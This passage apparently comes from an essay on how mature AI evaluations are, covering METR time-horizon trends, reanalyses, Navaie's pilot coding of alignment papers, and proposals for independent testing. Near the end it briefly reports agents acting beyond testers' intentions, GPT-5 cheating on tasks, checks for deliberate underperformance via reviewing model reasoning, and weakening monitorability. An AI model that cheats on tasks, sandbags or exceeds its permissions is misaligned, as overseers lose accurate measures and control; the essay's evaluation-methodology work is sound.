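METR did add longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

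In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative. METR measured 27 hours in November, which is close to her original median, but it used new tasks, so the two numbers aren't on quite the same scale. As with other benchmarks, the trend in the scores predicted the next year's score fairly well.

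The growth rate also seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The check did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and could affect the doubling time as well.

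Progress may also be uneven even when time horizons double steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

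### Coding papers for good practice

If scores are hard to interpret, one alternative is to count how often researchers follow good scientific practice. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a way to do this. Navaie argues that safety research needs stricter standards than most AI research because it has to show that a system will not fail badly even when someone is trying to make it fail, which a high average score can't establish.

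Navaie's method checks each paper for five yes-or-no markers. A pilot on ten alignment papers gave these results:

| Marker | Papers that had it | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Explicit uncertainty or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

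None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an attack by an external team on its main claim. The upper limit for this marker, 27.8%, comes from Wilson's formula for a proportion. When none of n papers is positive, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For ten papers this is 3.84/13.84.

Navaie's conclusion that independent verification "cannot be common" in alignment research is too strong. If one alignment paper in five had independent verification, a random sample of ten would include none about 11% of the time. The formula also assumes a simple random sample, but Navaie took a fixed number of papers from each of four areas. One person, who was also proposing the new standards, coded all ten. Navaie acknowledges the small sample and the single coder, and plans a study of at least 30 papers with two coders. If that study also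 found no verified papers, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

The mix of areas matters even more for the first marker. All four papers with worst-case results were about attacking models or making them robust, and none of the six papers on interpretability or training with human feedback had any. The 40% therefore just reflects how many papers Navaie took from each area. A forecaster would have to track each area separately, because the overall rate could rise if more researchers were simply working on attacks.

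Another problem with the verification marker is that a new paper can't cite a replication that hasn't happened yet. Several published defences against adversarial examples would have failed this marker when they appeared, even though other researchers soon tested them thoroughly and broke them. Coding papers again two or three years later would make the marker more accurate.

The high rate for explicit uncertainty also reflects a low bar, since a paper needs only a substantive discussion of its limitations to meet it. In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight papers with a more demanding system and found almost none of the structured records of uncertainty that the proposed standards require.

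### What better evaluations would look like

Agreement between independent testers would be one of the best signs of maturity. Two teams would test the same model with their own tasks and publish how the gap between their results compared with their stated margins of error. If those margins were wide, though, agreement would be almost meaningless. For Claude Opus 4.6, other estimates of 6 hours and 60 hours would both have fallen within METR's range.

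Current evidence falls well short of this. ErnestScribbler and Fithian both reanalysed METR's tasks and results, so they checked its calculations but not its measurements. Outsiders often can't check company data at all. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable.

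Evaluations should also predict how models behave after release. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert scores on a general capability index into METR's horizons. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that its human times are for people new to a project.

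A forecaster who corrects for the ratio by dividing by it might soon be using an outdated figure, because Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

Naam's comparison is about ability. For safety, a company could publish a forecast before releasing a model, such as how often it will exceed its permissions in real use, and later publish the actual rate. Recent experience suggests that such forecasts would be difficult to make. In several incidents, including the one at AISI, AI agents did things during tests that the testers had not intended.

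Testers already report uncertainty fairly well in some cases. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in its task lengths might lower the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. It also warned about measurements above 16 hours. A useful indicator would be how often a tester's stated ranges contain later, better estimates. The width of the ranges alone would be a poor indicator, since a tester could narrow them by ignoring sources of error.

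Worst-case testing is common in research on attacks, but Navaie's pilot found none elsewhere. Outside conferences, METR checked whether GPT-5 might be deliberately underperforming, which would make its measured abilities lower than its real ones. METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning, concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. Reviewing a model's reasoning may not keep working, because AISI reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

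A better measure than the number of evaluations that include an attack would be how much a safety score falls when a new team, with a stated budget and no stake in the result, tries to break the model. Weak attacks could easily inflate the number of evaluations, as happened with defences for image classifiers. If the fall in scores shrank each year while the attackers' budget stayed the same or grew, that would be good evidence that the original tests were getting closer to the worst case.
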